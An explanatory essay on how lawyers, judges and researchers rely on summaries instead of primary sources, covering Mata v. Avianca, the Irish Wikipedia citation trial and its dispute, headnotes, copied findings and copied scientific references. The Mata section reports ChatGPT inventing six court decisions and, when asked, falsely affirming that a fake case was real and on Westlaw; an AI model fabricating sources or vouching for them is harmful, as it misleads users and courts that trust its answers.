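# How professionals come to substitute convenient AI answers for primary sources

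## What a primary source is and why professionals must check it

Lawyers, doctors and researchers have to base their work on primary sources, the original documents that carry authority or evidence, such as judgments, statutes and studies. Reading a primary source takes time, and a shorter text that reports what it says is usually available. These secondary summaries include Wikipedia articles, headnotes (editors' summaries at the top of published judgments) and, since late 2022, answers from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Substitution means using a summary in place of a primary source that one has a duty to read. People did this long before AI. The best-known case involving AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023.

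### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years to sue. The flight was in August 2019, and Mata sued in February 2022. His lawyers needed legal authority for their argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

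Judge P. Kevin Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described what happened next in his *Mata v. Avianca* opinion on sanctions, the penalties a court imposes for misconduct. The research fell to Steven Schwartz, who had litigated for about thirty years and, by his own account, only in state courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial databases of case law. It used Fastcase, and its subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz tried Fastcase without success. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he assumed that it was "like a super search engine".

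Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit. The answer was general and cited no cases, so he asked for some, with prompts such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist. Schwartz wrote the brief without the full text of any decision ChatGPT gave him, quoting from the excerpts on his screen.

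Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had reviewed it for flow and grammar but had read none of the cases, and there was no evidence that he asked Schwartz how he found them.

Avianca's lawyers tried to read the cases. Two weeks later they told the court that they could not find most of them, listed seven by name, and added that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed the missing cases were unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. The judge searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written,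 with ChatGPT's excerpts attached.

The excerpts looked like judgments, with docket numbers and the names of real judges, but reading them was enough to show that they were not genuine. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court in Atlanta, starts as Susan Varghese's claim over a death and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent.

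Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The timing of this exchange is in dispute. In his May affidavit, Schwartz strongly suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court. In his June declaration, he said he had asked after Judge Castel first threatened sanctions, when he already doubted that the case was real. Castel treated the shifting accounts as a sign of bad faith. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's answer removed a lawyer's doubts, but it does show that asking a chatbot whether a case is real is a poor way to check.

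The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them, less than some later penalties. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. He found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith by defending cases he had looked for and failed to find. LoDuca's bad faith began earlier, when he signed without making any inquiry.

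### What a citation lets a reader check

A citation gives the location of a source. The citation for *Varghese* was "925 F.3d 1339", which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Anyone with access to that volume can see that the page is part of a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. So *Varghese* was a fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist.

A misrepresented source, a real source cited for something it does not say, is harder to catch. The fake *Varghese* text had several, including *In re Rimstat*, which it cited as authority on bankruptcy. *Rimstat* is actually about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. A quick look-up would show that the case exists but would not reveal the error.

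Verification therefore means opening the cited source and confirming that it exists and supports the claim. Schwartz did a little of this when he found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, but asking ChatGPT about *Varghese* was not verification. False content that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) traces lawyers' surprise at hallucinations to a category error, in which they took the chatbot for a database of authorities. A chatbot generates text by predicting a plausible next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT as Schwartz used it could not look up volume 925, so its second answer was also a prediction.

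### Why courts depend on accurate citation

In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, earlier judgments are part of the law. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must or may follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority a precedent could have. It has theoretical authority if there is good reason to believe the judges got the law right, much as a careful study gives good reason to believe its result. It has practical authority if, roughly, the law is what the court stated *because* the court stated it. Common-law precedents have practical authority, and a lower court must follow a higher one even when it thinks the earlier decision was a mistake.

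A false citation is serious in court because a judge who accepts it applies a rule that no court ever made. One of the six fakes, *Miller v. United Airlines*, was attributed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court directly above Castel's own. If the case had been real and on point, he would have had to follow it.

Lord Neuberger wrote in the UK Supreme Court's *Willers v Joyce* (2016) that if junior courts did not accept senior courts' decisions on points of law, the law would become "anarchic" and lose its predictability. Leggatt, a judge of the same court, said in a speech that a judge without precedents would be sitting "under a palm tree", doing whatever seemed right. Both judges' arguments depend on the decisions presented to a court being real, though neither judge was talking about AI.

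Even an accurate summary cannot fully replace a judgment, because readers have to work out the binding part of the decision from the whole text. This part is the *ratio decidendi*, the proposition of law that settled the dispute. Judgments rarely label it, and when a judge does formulate it, later courts are not tied to that wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the old case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The manufacturer was liable to her although she had no contract with it. The rule behind that result could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The answer depends on the court's reasoning, but anyone who writes a one-line summary has already chosen one version for the reader.

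A later court can also "distinguish" a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a way that matters. The difference may be a fact that played no part in the earlier ruling, so a summary would reasonably omit it. A lawyer who has read only the summary won't be prepared if an opponent who has read the judgment raises that fact.

### What a signature vouches for

When lawyers sign or file a paper in an American federal court, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires them to have checked it first. They certify, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that, among other things, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous case for changing the law, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will.

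A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for having checked its contents, but does not guarantee that they are correct. One side of a contested motion usually turns out to be wrong, and an incorrect statement of law does not by itself break the rule.

The signer cannot pass responsibility for checking to anyone else. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), Justice Scalia wrote that the signing lawyer cannot leave the job to "some trusted subordinate" or to a partner, because the signature means that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". The same decision held that courts could punish only the signer, not the firm, but that rule has since changed, which is why the firm in *Mata* shared the penalty. LoDuca had an ordinary reason for not checking, which was that he trusted a colleague of twenty-five years, but the Court had ruled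 out that reason more than thirty years earlier.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit spelled out what the duty means for citations. A lawyer named Jae Lee had filed a reply brief that cited only two court decisions, one of which did not exist. The judges held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on, and said they could think of no other way to ensure that an argument has a basis in law. They also thought lawyers did not need a special rule about AI to know this. Some judges have written one anyway, including one in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, who permits AI tools but requires filers to certify that they have verified every cited source.

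Practice is looser than this doctrine. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, complains that lawyers too often sign court papers by rote, without considering whether the contents hold up. Richmond also points out that in English practice at the time of Thomas More, the signature certified only that a document was in proper form. The idea that it also certified good grounds seems to date from the 1800s. LoDuca's check for flow and grammar would have come closer to meeting the older standard.

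### Finding, understanding and replacing

Professionals may still use summaries. Whether doing so is a problem depends on what they do next, and people tend to confuse three possibilities.

A summary can help a professional *find* a source. A lawyer with a question about time limits might find a case in a legal encyclopedia's footnote, then read and cite the judgment itself. Castel's opinion begins by listing legal encyclopedias among the aids that good lawyers appropriately use, and he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

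A summary can help readers *understand* a source they also read. The UK Supreme Court published a press summary of *Willers v Joyce*, a fairly technical decision about which of two conflicting rulings a trial judge should follow. Bracketed numbers in the summary refer to paragraphs of the judgment, so a reader can trace the remark about anarchy to paragraph 4. A trainee lawyer might read the summary first to get her bearings, then read the judgment with the summary beside her. The summary will probably influence how she reads the judgment, but she can use the judgment to correct any wrong impression.

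Substitution occurs only when a professional uses the summary *instead* of the source, as Schwartz did when he quoted *Varghese* from ChatGPT's excerpts without having the court's judgment.

It is easy to slide from using AI to find sources into using it to replace them. Lee told the Second Circuit that she had used ChatGPT for "assistance in case identification" after her own long search had failed. She was using it to find a source, and a careful lawyer could have typed the same prompt and received the same answer. That lawyer would then have tried to open the case and discovered within minutes that it did not exist.

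By this definition, professionals can substitute without using AI, and even when the answer they rely on is correct. LoDuca never used ChatGPT, but he substituted when he relied on Schwartz's draft for what the cases held. If *Varghese* had been real and the excerpt accurate, Schwartz would still have failed to read the case, though probably no one would have known.

### Why most of the evidence comes from law

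That last point makes substitution hard to study, because it mostly comes to light when the summary was wrong and somebody checked. Somebody is most likely to check in law, where court filings are generally public and their citations are precise enough to test. The other side also has a motive to test them, since a bad citation helps its case. If the judge imposes sanctions under Rule 11, the order must describe the conduct and give the basis for punishing it, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit has stressed. In *Mata* this process produced sworn testimony, a log of prompts and a 34-page opinion, whereas a doctor who trusts a wrong summary of a drug trial leaves no comparable record.

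In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations. They note that when filers don't check their citations, the work falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges.

But it includes only substitutions that went wrong and that someone caught. It leaves out advice that never reached a court, and it probably undercounts misrepresented sources, because looking up a fake case is enough to show that it doesn't exist, while someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument.

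## How Wikipedia articles changed what Irish judges cited

Court records of fake citations mostly show substitutions that went wrong, but an experiment can detect reliance on summaries even when the summaries are accurate and nobody admits to using them. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in the Irish courts. Law students and faculty at Maynooth University wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers published 77 randomly chosen articles, kept the other 77 offline, and counted how often later judgments cited each case.

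High Court judgments cited the cases with published Wikipedia articles considerably more often. Several Irish judges reject the finding, and it's still unclear whether the Wikipedia readers were judges, their assistants or the lawyers who appeared before them.

### Open citation of Wikipedia

American judges have cited Wikipedia openly since 2004, mainly on questions of fact. In *Fire Insurance Exchange v. Oltmanns* (2012), for example, the Utah Court of Appeals referred to it when discussing the term "jet ski". Thompson and colleagues count at least 117 such cases in state courts and 326 in federal courts by 2010, and 545 in state courts and 1,834 in federal courts by October 2022. The later figures come from a search for references to Wikipedia, so they may include cases in which judges mentioned it only to reject it.

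Some judges have scorned online sources. A federal judge in Texas wrote in 1999 that "any evidence procured off the Internet is adequate for almost nothing". In a 2012 Irish case, the High Court judge thought a lawyer had been sensible not to rely on passages that cited Wikipedia.

When a judge cites Wikipedia for the meaning of "jet ski", the losing side can look up the article and object to it. But a judge who learned from Wikipedia what a precedent decided would have no reason to mention Wikipedia, because the authority is the judgment. The citation would look the same whether the judge had read the judgment or only the article about it, so counting open citations of Wikipedia can't reveal this kind of use.

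### How the trial worked

Thompson had already run a similar trial with chemistry articles. Brian McKenzie of Maynooth read about that trial while teaching students to write for Wikipedia and suggested repeating it with court cases, according to *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, an account from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Thompson works.

Ireland suited the purpose because it has a common-law system, with the Supreme Court above the Court of Appeal and the High Court, and Wikipedia had almost no coverage of its case law. Legal Cheek, a legal news site, reported that only nine Supreme Court judgments had an article beforehand. In the United States, the important cases already had articles, so researchers would have had to use minor cases and wait much longer for a result.

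Students wrote the articles under faculty supervision and could use the same legal materials as judges and their assistants, according to *Trial by Internet*, a 2022 preprint by Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues. The ethics boards of both universities approved the trial, and the judges did not know about it. The articles averaged a little under 1,000 words, and the team wrote them to appear near the top of a Google search for the case. Search engines often show Wikipedia text beside the results, so someone who searched for a case could read part of the summary without opening the article.

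The researchers sorted the cases into pairs from the same area of law and the same year, matched as closely as possible on how often judges and the media had cited them. The two cases in each pair were about different topics, so readers of an article on one were unlikely to go on to the other. The researchers then chose one case from each pair at random and published its article.

Pairing mattered because some cases were cited far more often than others. One had 199 neutral citations (mentions as general legal background) and some had none. Without it, chance could have put most of the frequently cited cases in one group, since there were only 154 in total. Even with pairing, the cases with published articles had averaged 19.4 neutral citations before the trial and the others 24.6, a difference small enough to be chance.

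The researchers then calculated the change in each group's average monthly citations per case from before publication to after, and subtracted the offline group's change from the published group's. This method, called difference in differences, cancels out any lasting difference in popularity between the groups and any event that affected both equally, such as a court vacation.

The High Court figures show the arithmetic. After publication, monthly citations of the offline cases fell by 0.089 per case, while citations of the published cases rose by 0.042. The difference between the two changes is 0.131, the estimated effect of having an article. The researchers calculated it with a regression:

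$$\text{citations} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{Wiki} \times \text{After}) + \beta_2\,\text{Wiki} + \beta_3\,\text{After} + \pi + \varepsilon$$

*Wiki* is 1 for a case whose article went online and 0 for the others. *After* is 1 in the months after publication and 0 before. π adjusts for differences between pairs, and ε is the variation left over. β₁ is the effect of an article.

### More citations, but only in the High Court

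With the adjustment for pairs, Thompson and colleagues found these effects:

| Courts citing the case | Change in monthly citations per case | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three courts | +0.122 | 0.074 |
| High Court | +0.129 | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.885 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.931 |

The p-value is the probability that random assignment would produce a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect.

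Across all courts, citations rose 23% on a base of 0.52 a month. The p-value was a marginal 0.074, or 0.117 without the adjustment for pairs. If this were the only result, the trial would be suggestive at best.

The High Court result is much stronger. The rise of 0.129 citations a month was 66% of the earlier rate of 0.193, enough to take a case from one High Court citation every five months to one every three. Over the months that the articles were online, the rise comes to roughly 85 extra citations across all 77 cases. The higher courts showed no effect, and the difference between them and the High Court was statistically significant. The combined result is probably so uncertain because most citations of these cases came from outside the High Court, and including them added random variation but no effect.

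The 66% effect is relative to how often High Court judges would have cited the published cases without articles, not how often they had cited them before. After adjusting for pairs, citations of the published cases hardly changed, while citations of the offline cases fell by 0.130 a month. The researchers attribute the general fall to court vacations and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the articles that went online were chosen by lot, the offline cases are a fair guide to what would have happened to the published cases without articles. The articles seem to have protected their cases from the fall.

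The pandemic also complicates the trial in other ways. The researchers published seven articles in April 2019, four in October 2019 and the remaining 66 in May 2020, and their data stop at the end of December 2020. For most of the articles, the "after" period covers only seven months, when court business was disrupted. The disruption affected both cases in each pair, so it can't easily explain why citations to one rose relative to the other, and allowing for the pandemic in the regression left the all-courts estimate at 0.122. But seven unusual months are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a normal year or how long it would last.

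The researchers also had to change their method because of the pandemic. They had registered their analysis plan in advance to guard against choosing whichever method gave the most striking answer. The plan was to analyse the logarithm of citations, which would have measured proportional changes. But courts decided fewer cases in 2020, so citation counts were often at or near zero. Zero has no logarithm, and the usual remedy of adding one to every count is inaccurate for such small numbers, so the researchers analysed the plain counts instead.

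That is a good reason, though the result still deserves a little less credit than if the team had kept to its plan. But the High Court finding holds up under other methods. In a statistical model designed for counts, the estimated effect was roughly a doubling. The team also repeated the analysis 77 times, leaving out a different pair each time. The effect remained positive and significant at the 1% level in every run, so it doesn't depend on one famous case.

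### Why the High Court might differ

Thompson and colleagues suggest workload as the explanation. The High Court usually hears a case first, so its judges have to establish the facts from witnesses before they apply the law. Appeal judges generally take those facts as given. The High Court also had less help, with one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments between January 2019 and January 2021, compared with one for every 26 in the appellate courts. When Mary Irvine retired as the High Court's president in 2022, she said it needed 17 or 18 more judges, an increase of about 40%.

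Someone with little time might well look for a summary of a precedent. Wikipedia's appeared in an ordinary web search, while professional summaries were in commercial databases and often in the "book of authorities", the bundle of earlier judgments that the two sides' lawyers jointly give the court.

The trial didn't test this explanation directly, because nobody assigned workloads at random. The High Court also differs from the appellate courts in other ways that could matter. Before a dispute reaches an appeal, for instance, lawyers have argued over the precedents at least once and a judge has written about them, so a web page is less likely to influence which ones the appellate judges cite. Supreme Court judges may also know their own court's decisions well enough not to need a summary. The pattern is consistent with time pressure driving people to convenient summaries, but it rests on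 a comparison of three courts. A better test would compare busy and less busy judges within the High Court.

The researchers also found that citations rose more for cases whose articles had more page views. This fits the idea that people read the articles and then cited the cases, but it could equally be that cases that come up in a lot of litigation attract both citations and readers.

### Whether the articles' wording reached the judgments

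Extra citations don't prove that anyone relied on a Wikipedia article instead of reading the judgment. A lawyer could have found a case on Wikipedia, followed the link to the judgment and read all of it. Using Wikipedia just to find sources is harmless, except that cases without an article might get overlooked.

To see whether people had used the articles' content, the researchers compared the wording of the articles with that of the judgments that later cited the cases. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, ignoring word order, and gave distinctive words more weight than common ones such as "the". They then used a score called cosine similarity to measure how closely the lists matched.

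Any judgment that cites a case will share some vocabulary with a summary of that case, because both cover the same subject. Nobody outside the project could have read the 77 offline articles, so their similarity to later judgments shows how much overlap comes from the subject alone. After publication, similarity increased more for the published articles than for the offline ones.

The overlap could also have come from quotations, because the articles quoted the Supreme Court's judgments and a High Court judge who had read the original might quote the same passages. The researchers removed the quotations and ran the comparison again. The extra similarity remained, which suggests that some of it came from the students' own explanations of the cases.

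This evidence is weaker than the evidence from citation counts. The p-values ranged from 0.035 to 0.137 depending on the version of the analysis. The scores have no natural scale, so the increase of around 0.01 can't be converted into a number of borrowed sentences. Matching word frequencies also don't establish copying. Thompson and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia was more than a route to the underlying case, and the results suggest this.

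Readers influenced by an article may also have read the judgment. A judicial assistant who used the article only to help her understand the judgment might still echo the article's vocabulary in her draft. The similarity test would give the same result for her as for someone who never opened the judgment.

The trial also gives no evidence that the articles led to mistakes. Larry Donnelly, a law lecturer in Galway who had no part in the trial, made this point in Newstalk's *Use of Wikipedia by Irish judges worrying but not surprising*, although he still found reliance on Wikipedia worrying. These articles were probably better than most because trained supervisors had overseen them, but readers had no way of knowing that. An anonymous stranger with no legal knowledge could have written the text.

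### Judges or their lawyers

Wikipedia could have influenced the judgments in two main ways. Judges and their assistants might have looked up cases there themselves, or lawyers might have used it to prepare their arguments, and judges then cited the cases the lawyers had cited. Lawyers' filings would show which happened more often, but the researchers could not readily get them.

The researchers looked for indirect evidence in how High Court judgments used the cases. A legal database had classified most of the citations as positive (invoking a precedent to support the decision), negative (distinguishing the precedent) or neutral (describing the general law).

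The researchers reasoned that lawyers on both sides would use Wikipedia about equally. If only lawyers used it, judges would rely on some of the cases with articles and distinguish others, so positive and negative citations should both rise. If judges or their assistants used it while writing decisions, they would mostly look for support, so positive citations should rise more. Positive citations rose by 0.017 a month and negative ones by 0.001, with a p-value of 0.083 for the difference.

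That is weak evidence for a claim about what judges do in their offices. The p-value is marginal, and negative citations were rare even before the trial, when the 154 cases averaged 0.42 each, compared with 3.0 positive ones. If an article had increased both kinds by the same percentage, positive citations would still have risen about seven times as much in absolute terms. The researchers tested absolute increases, so they could have found a difference even if people looking for support were no more likely than others to use Wikipedia.

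Neutral citations rose by 0.108 a month, about six-sevenths of the total increase in citations. The argument about support and contrast has little bearing on these. A neutral citation might come from a lawyer's standard paragraph on the law, from a judge's own background reading, or from an assistant who needed an authority for an uncontroversial point.

Lawyers may not affect both sides of a judgment equally either. Judges presumably take more from the arguments they accept than from the ones they reject, so a case that the winning side's lawyers found on Wikipedia would often appear in the judgment as support. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that such a combination could explain the pattern, but they prefer the simpler explanation that at least some of the effect came directly from judges or their staff. That is plausible, though their data can't rule out that the whole effect came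 through lawyers.

### The judges' objections

High Court judges objected as soon as the preprint appeared in July 2022, and judicial sources expressed concerns about its methods in The Irish Times' *Research suggesting Wikipedia may influence legal reasoning of Irish judges 'clearly wrong'* (2022). An amended version changed the conclusion from "judges do rely on Wikipedia" to "legal professionals do rely on Wikipedia". Richard Humphreys, a High Court judge, took this as a partial admission that lawyers' submissions drive citations, according to The Irish Times' *Judges and academics in fresh row over research claiming Wikipedia used for judgments* (2023). Brian Flanagan, one of the researchers, replied that the conclusion was unchanged and that the best explanation was still that judges or their assistants used Wikipedia.

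In April 2023 Humphreys and six current or former judicial assistants published a study of their own. RTÉ's *Study claims no 'Wikipedia effect' in rulings by Irish judges* reported that they wanted the original authors to retract their paper or make major changes to it. They objected that the original study used a commercial database instead of the courts' own website, and that it compared many years of citations before the articles appeared with a short period afterwards.

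Neither objection weakens the finding much. Thompson and colleagues checked the commercial data against the courts' website and found a difference of less than 1%. The long "before" period applied to both groups, and the results were similar when they used only the 28 months before publication and the seven months after.

The judges' team also had new results, which are harder to answer, from comparing citations in the two years before the articles appeared with the two years after. The Irish Times reported in *New study rejects research suggestions that Wikipedia content shapes High Court judgments* (2023) that citations changed by exactly the same amount for cases with and without an article. Flanagan replied that citations of the cases with articles had jumped immediately after the articles were published, unlike in any period in the previous two years.

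Both observations could be correct. An effect that was strong for seven months and then faded would be hard to see over two years. Combining all the courts in one count would also make a High Court effect harder to detect, as it did in the original trial. But the result from the first seven months may have been a fluke. The very low p-value for the High Court is evidence against a fluke but doesn't rule it out.

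Humphreys's team also traced the sources of the citations in a representative group of judgments. A large majority came from lawyers' written or oral submissions, or from material mentioned in them. This kind of evidence, which the trial lacked, makes it unlikely that many judges were searching Wikipedia for cases nobody had mentioned.

Wikipedia may still have influenced judgments. Lawyers may have found the cases there, and judges may have used it to choose among the cases that the lawyers gave them. MIT CSAIL describes an imaginary judge who googles the decisions in one side's brief, reads about them on Wikipedia to confirm that they resemble the case at hand, and paraphrases the articles in a draft. All of that judge's citations would trace back to a lawyer's brief.

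The dispute has continued since the trial appeared in a journal in 2024. Maynooth University's *Colleagues reject judicial criticism ...* (2025) announced a formal reply to the judges in May 2025. The researchers now argue that lawyers and their submissions could not have caused the effect alone, according to Irish Legal News' *Fresh fuel poured on debate over Wikipedia influence on judgments*. They were less firm in 2024, when they called the evidence suggestive and asked future researchers to obtain the lawyers' filings. A version of the original paper also came out in *The Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence* in May 2025. Humphreys's team had submitted its critique to the handbook by invitation, but the table of contents in Bauer's *Hot Off The Press* (2025) does not include it.

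No independent team appears to have repeated the trial. The most useful next step may be a smaller study comparing the cases lawyers cited in their submissions with the cases judges then cited. If lawyers began citing the 77 cases more often once the articles were online, the effect came at least partly through the lawyers. If lawyers cited those cases no more than before but judges cited them more often, the judges or their assistants were probably reading Wikipedia.

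## Headnotes, party briefs and copied citations before AI

Lawyers were relying on summaries of judgments long before the website tested in the Irish trial. In 1906, the U.S. Supreme Court rebuked the federal government's lawyers for doing so.

### Headnotes and syllabi

Publishers and official court reporters have long printed headnotes above judgments to save readers time. The U.S. Supreme Court calls its official headnote a syllabus, and an employee called the Reporter of Decisions writes it. Frank Wagner, a former Reporter, explains in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) that he boiled the main opinion down to its "bare bones". The chambers of the justice who wrote the opinion then approved the result.

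That makes a modern syllabus an unusually reliable summary, but it still isn't law. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the government relied on the headnote to an earlier case, *Hawley v. Diller*. The headnote supported the government's argument better than the judgment did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* quotes the Court's answer that a headnote is "not the work of the court" and only gives the reporter's understanding of the decision. The Court added that this reporter had misunderstood the scope of *Hawley*.

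The first point did not depend on the second. Only a court can set a precedent, so even a perfectly accurate headnote would not bind anyone. The Court did note that statutes in some states set a different rule.

Every syllabus now carries a notice, citing *Detroit Timber*, that it is not part of the Court's opinion. Lawyers still asked Wagner a few times whether they could cite the syllabus instead of the opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought busy judges and lawyers often had time to read only the syllabus, and she added facts and reasoning to the syllabuses of her own opinions.

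The reporter who misread *Hawley*, John Chandler Bancroft Davis, also wrote the headnote to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886), a U.S. Supreme Court case about railroad taxes. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. Davis's headnote begins by stating that the defendant corporations are persons under this clause. The Court's unanimous opinion does not mention the question.

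Davis took the rule from Chief Justice Morrison Waite. He recorded that Waite told the lawyers before argument that the Court did not want to hear them on this point, because all the justices thought the amendment applied to these corporations. According to Wagner, who draws on a biography of Waite, Davis then asked Waite whether he had the remark right. Waite replied that he did, more or less, and left it to Davis whether to mention it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision".

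Davis included the remark in his account of the case and put the rule in the headnote, as if the Court had decided it. A later volume of the official reports, available on Justia, describes the constitutional questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)". But the Court cited *Santa Clara* as authority for the rule in 1889 and again in 1978.

These citations don't prove that the later justices read only the headnote, since Waite's remark is also in the printed report and they may have thought it good enough. But the rule isn't in the opinion itself. Wagner concludes that the Court ratified the rule by citing it in later decisions. Repeating a scientific mistake doesn't make it correct, but in a system of precedent, a mistaken account of a court's decision can become law if the court accepts it.

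### Judges who adopt a party's text

A judge who decides a case without a jury has to write findings of fact, which set out what the evidence showed. Some judges ask the winning side's lawyers for a draft. This saves time, but the summary of the evidence then comes from people whose job was to present it in one side's favour.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, sued for sex discrimination after the city chose a 24-year-old man over her to run its recreation programmes. After a two-day trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyers to write more detailed findings. The city objected at length to the lawyers' draft, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from it.

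The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, examined these findings with extra suspicion because of how the judge had prepared them, and reversed the decision. It had already reviewed a more extreme case, *Cuthbertson v. Biggers Brothers* (1983, available on Justia), in which a trial judge adopted 24 pages from the winners' lawyers with trivial changes to three of them.

The Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory. It criticised judges who copy findings word for word, and it warned that lawyers who already know they have won may exaggerate. But it said that even copied findings "are those of the court". An appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous, meaning it is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake. A judge who copies therefore gets as much deference as one who writes every word. Anderson's judge had not simply copied, so the Court did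 not have to apply this principle to the harder case of a judge who had.

LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects some harder cases. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), the trial judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its spelling mistakes. The decision referred readers to numbered "Facts" that were in a different document. But the judge had also made about 94 changes, so the appeals court was certain that the judge had read the brief. The same court had earlier cancelled an injunction in *Machlett Laboratories v. Techny Industries* because the trial judge had issued a party's findings without reading them. Copied spelling mistakes can show where a text came from, but not whether the person who copied it had read it.

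American appeals courts are stricter about opinions, in which judges explain their reasoning. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), the Third Circuit refused to condone an opinion that was essentially the winning side's draft, because an opinion should show the parties that the judge has thought about their arguments. Canada's Supreme Court was more lenient in *Cojocaru* (2013), calling judicial copying a long-standing and accepted practice. But it said courts could set aside a judgment if the copying would convince a reasonable person that the judge had not considered the case independently.

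Judges also take facts from amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, which are filed by outside groups, often with a strong interest in the result. *The Trouble With Amicus Facts* (Larsen, 2014) examines the Supreme Court's use of these briefs for general facts about the world, such as whether violent video games harm children. Over five years, about one in five of the justices' citations to amicus briefs supported a factual claim. The ABA Journal's *Some SCOTUS amicus briefs cite unsupported 'facts'* puts the number of these factual citations at 124.

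More than two-thirds of the time, the justice cited only the brief, not the study or article behind it. The parties had contested fewer than a third of the claims. *Testimony of Professor Allison Orr Larsen* (Larsen, 2021) reported an unpublished update covering 2014 to 2018, in which the parties had left 93% of 277 such claims uncontested.

Some claims that justices took from amicus briefs had little support. In a 2013 copyright case, Justice Stephen Breyer relied on an amicus brief for the figure of 200 million foreign-published books in American libraries. The brief had taken the figure from a blog that no longer exists, according to The Week's *SCOTUS doesn't bother to fact check its sources*. Still, a justice who cites only the brief may have read the study it cites, and an uncontested claim may be true.

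Larsen's most controversial example is *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), on a federal abortion law. Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged that he had found no reliable data, but wrote that some women come to regret their abortions and that severe depression can follow. He cited a brief from Sandra Cano and 180 other women. The relevant pages relied on David Reardon, an anti-abortion researcher whose work Larsen describes as a minority view in psychology. A reader could not have learned that from the brief's cover or opening statement.

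The news organisation ProPublica later checked two dozen Supreme Court cases that cited facts about the outside world and found false, misleading or unsupported claims in seven, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court can 'botch the truth,' review finds*. Some of the claims came from amicus briefs, but the justices seem to have introduced others through their own research, so better briefs would solve only part of the problem.

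### Copied references and misquoted papers

Scientists don't usually have an opponent who looks up their citations. But when they copy references from other papers, they sometimes copy the mistakes too. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used those mistakes to estimate how often copying happens.

Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. There are thousands of ways to get a four-digit page number wrong, so scientists would rarely make the same mistake by chance. The other 151 misprints were repeats, and Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred that their authors had copied them. If the 45 people who first made each mistake had all consulted the original, the share of citers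 who did so would be

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

where *D* is the number of distinct misprints and *T* is the total.

Those 45 people may have been copying too, and may have made their mistakes while doing so. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reaches the same figure without assuming that these people had read the paper. Someone who copies a reference doesn't know whether it contains a misprint, so people should copy wrong references as often as correct ones. Each misprint was repeated 151/45, or about 3.4, times on average. If each reference taken from the original paper also led to about 3.4 copies, then one reference in 4.4 came from the original, which is again 23%. Allowing for new errors during copying lowers this to 22%.

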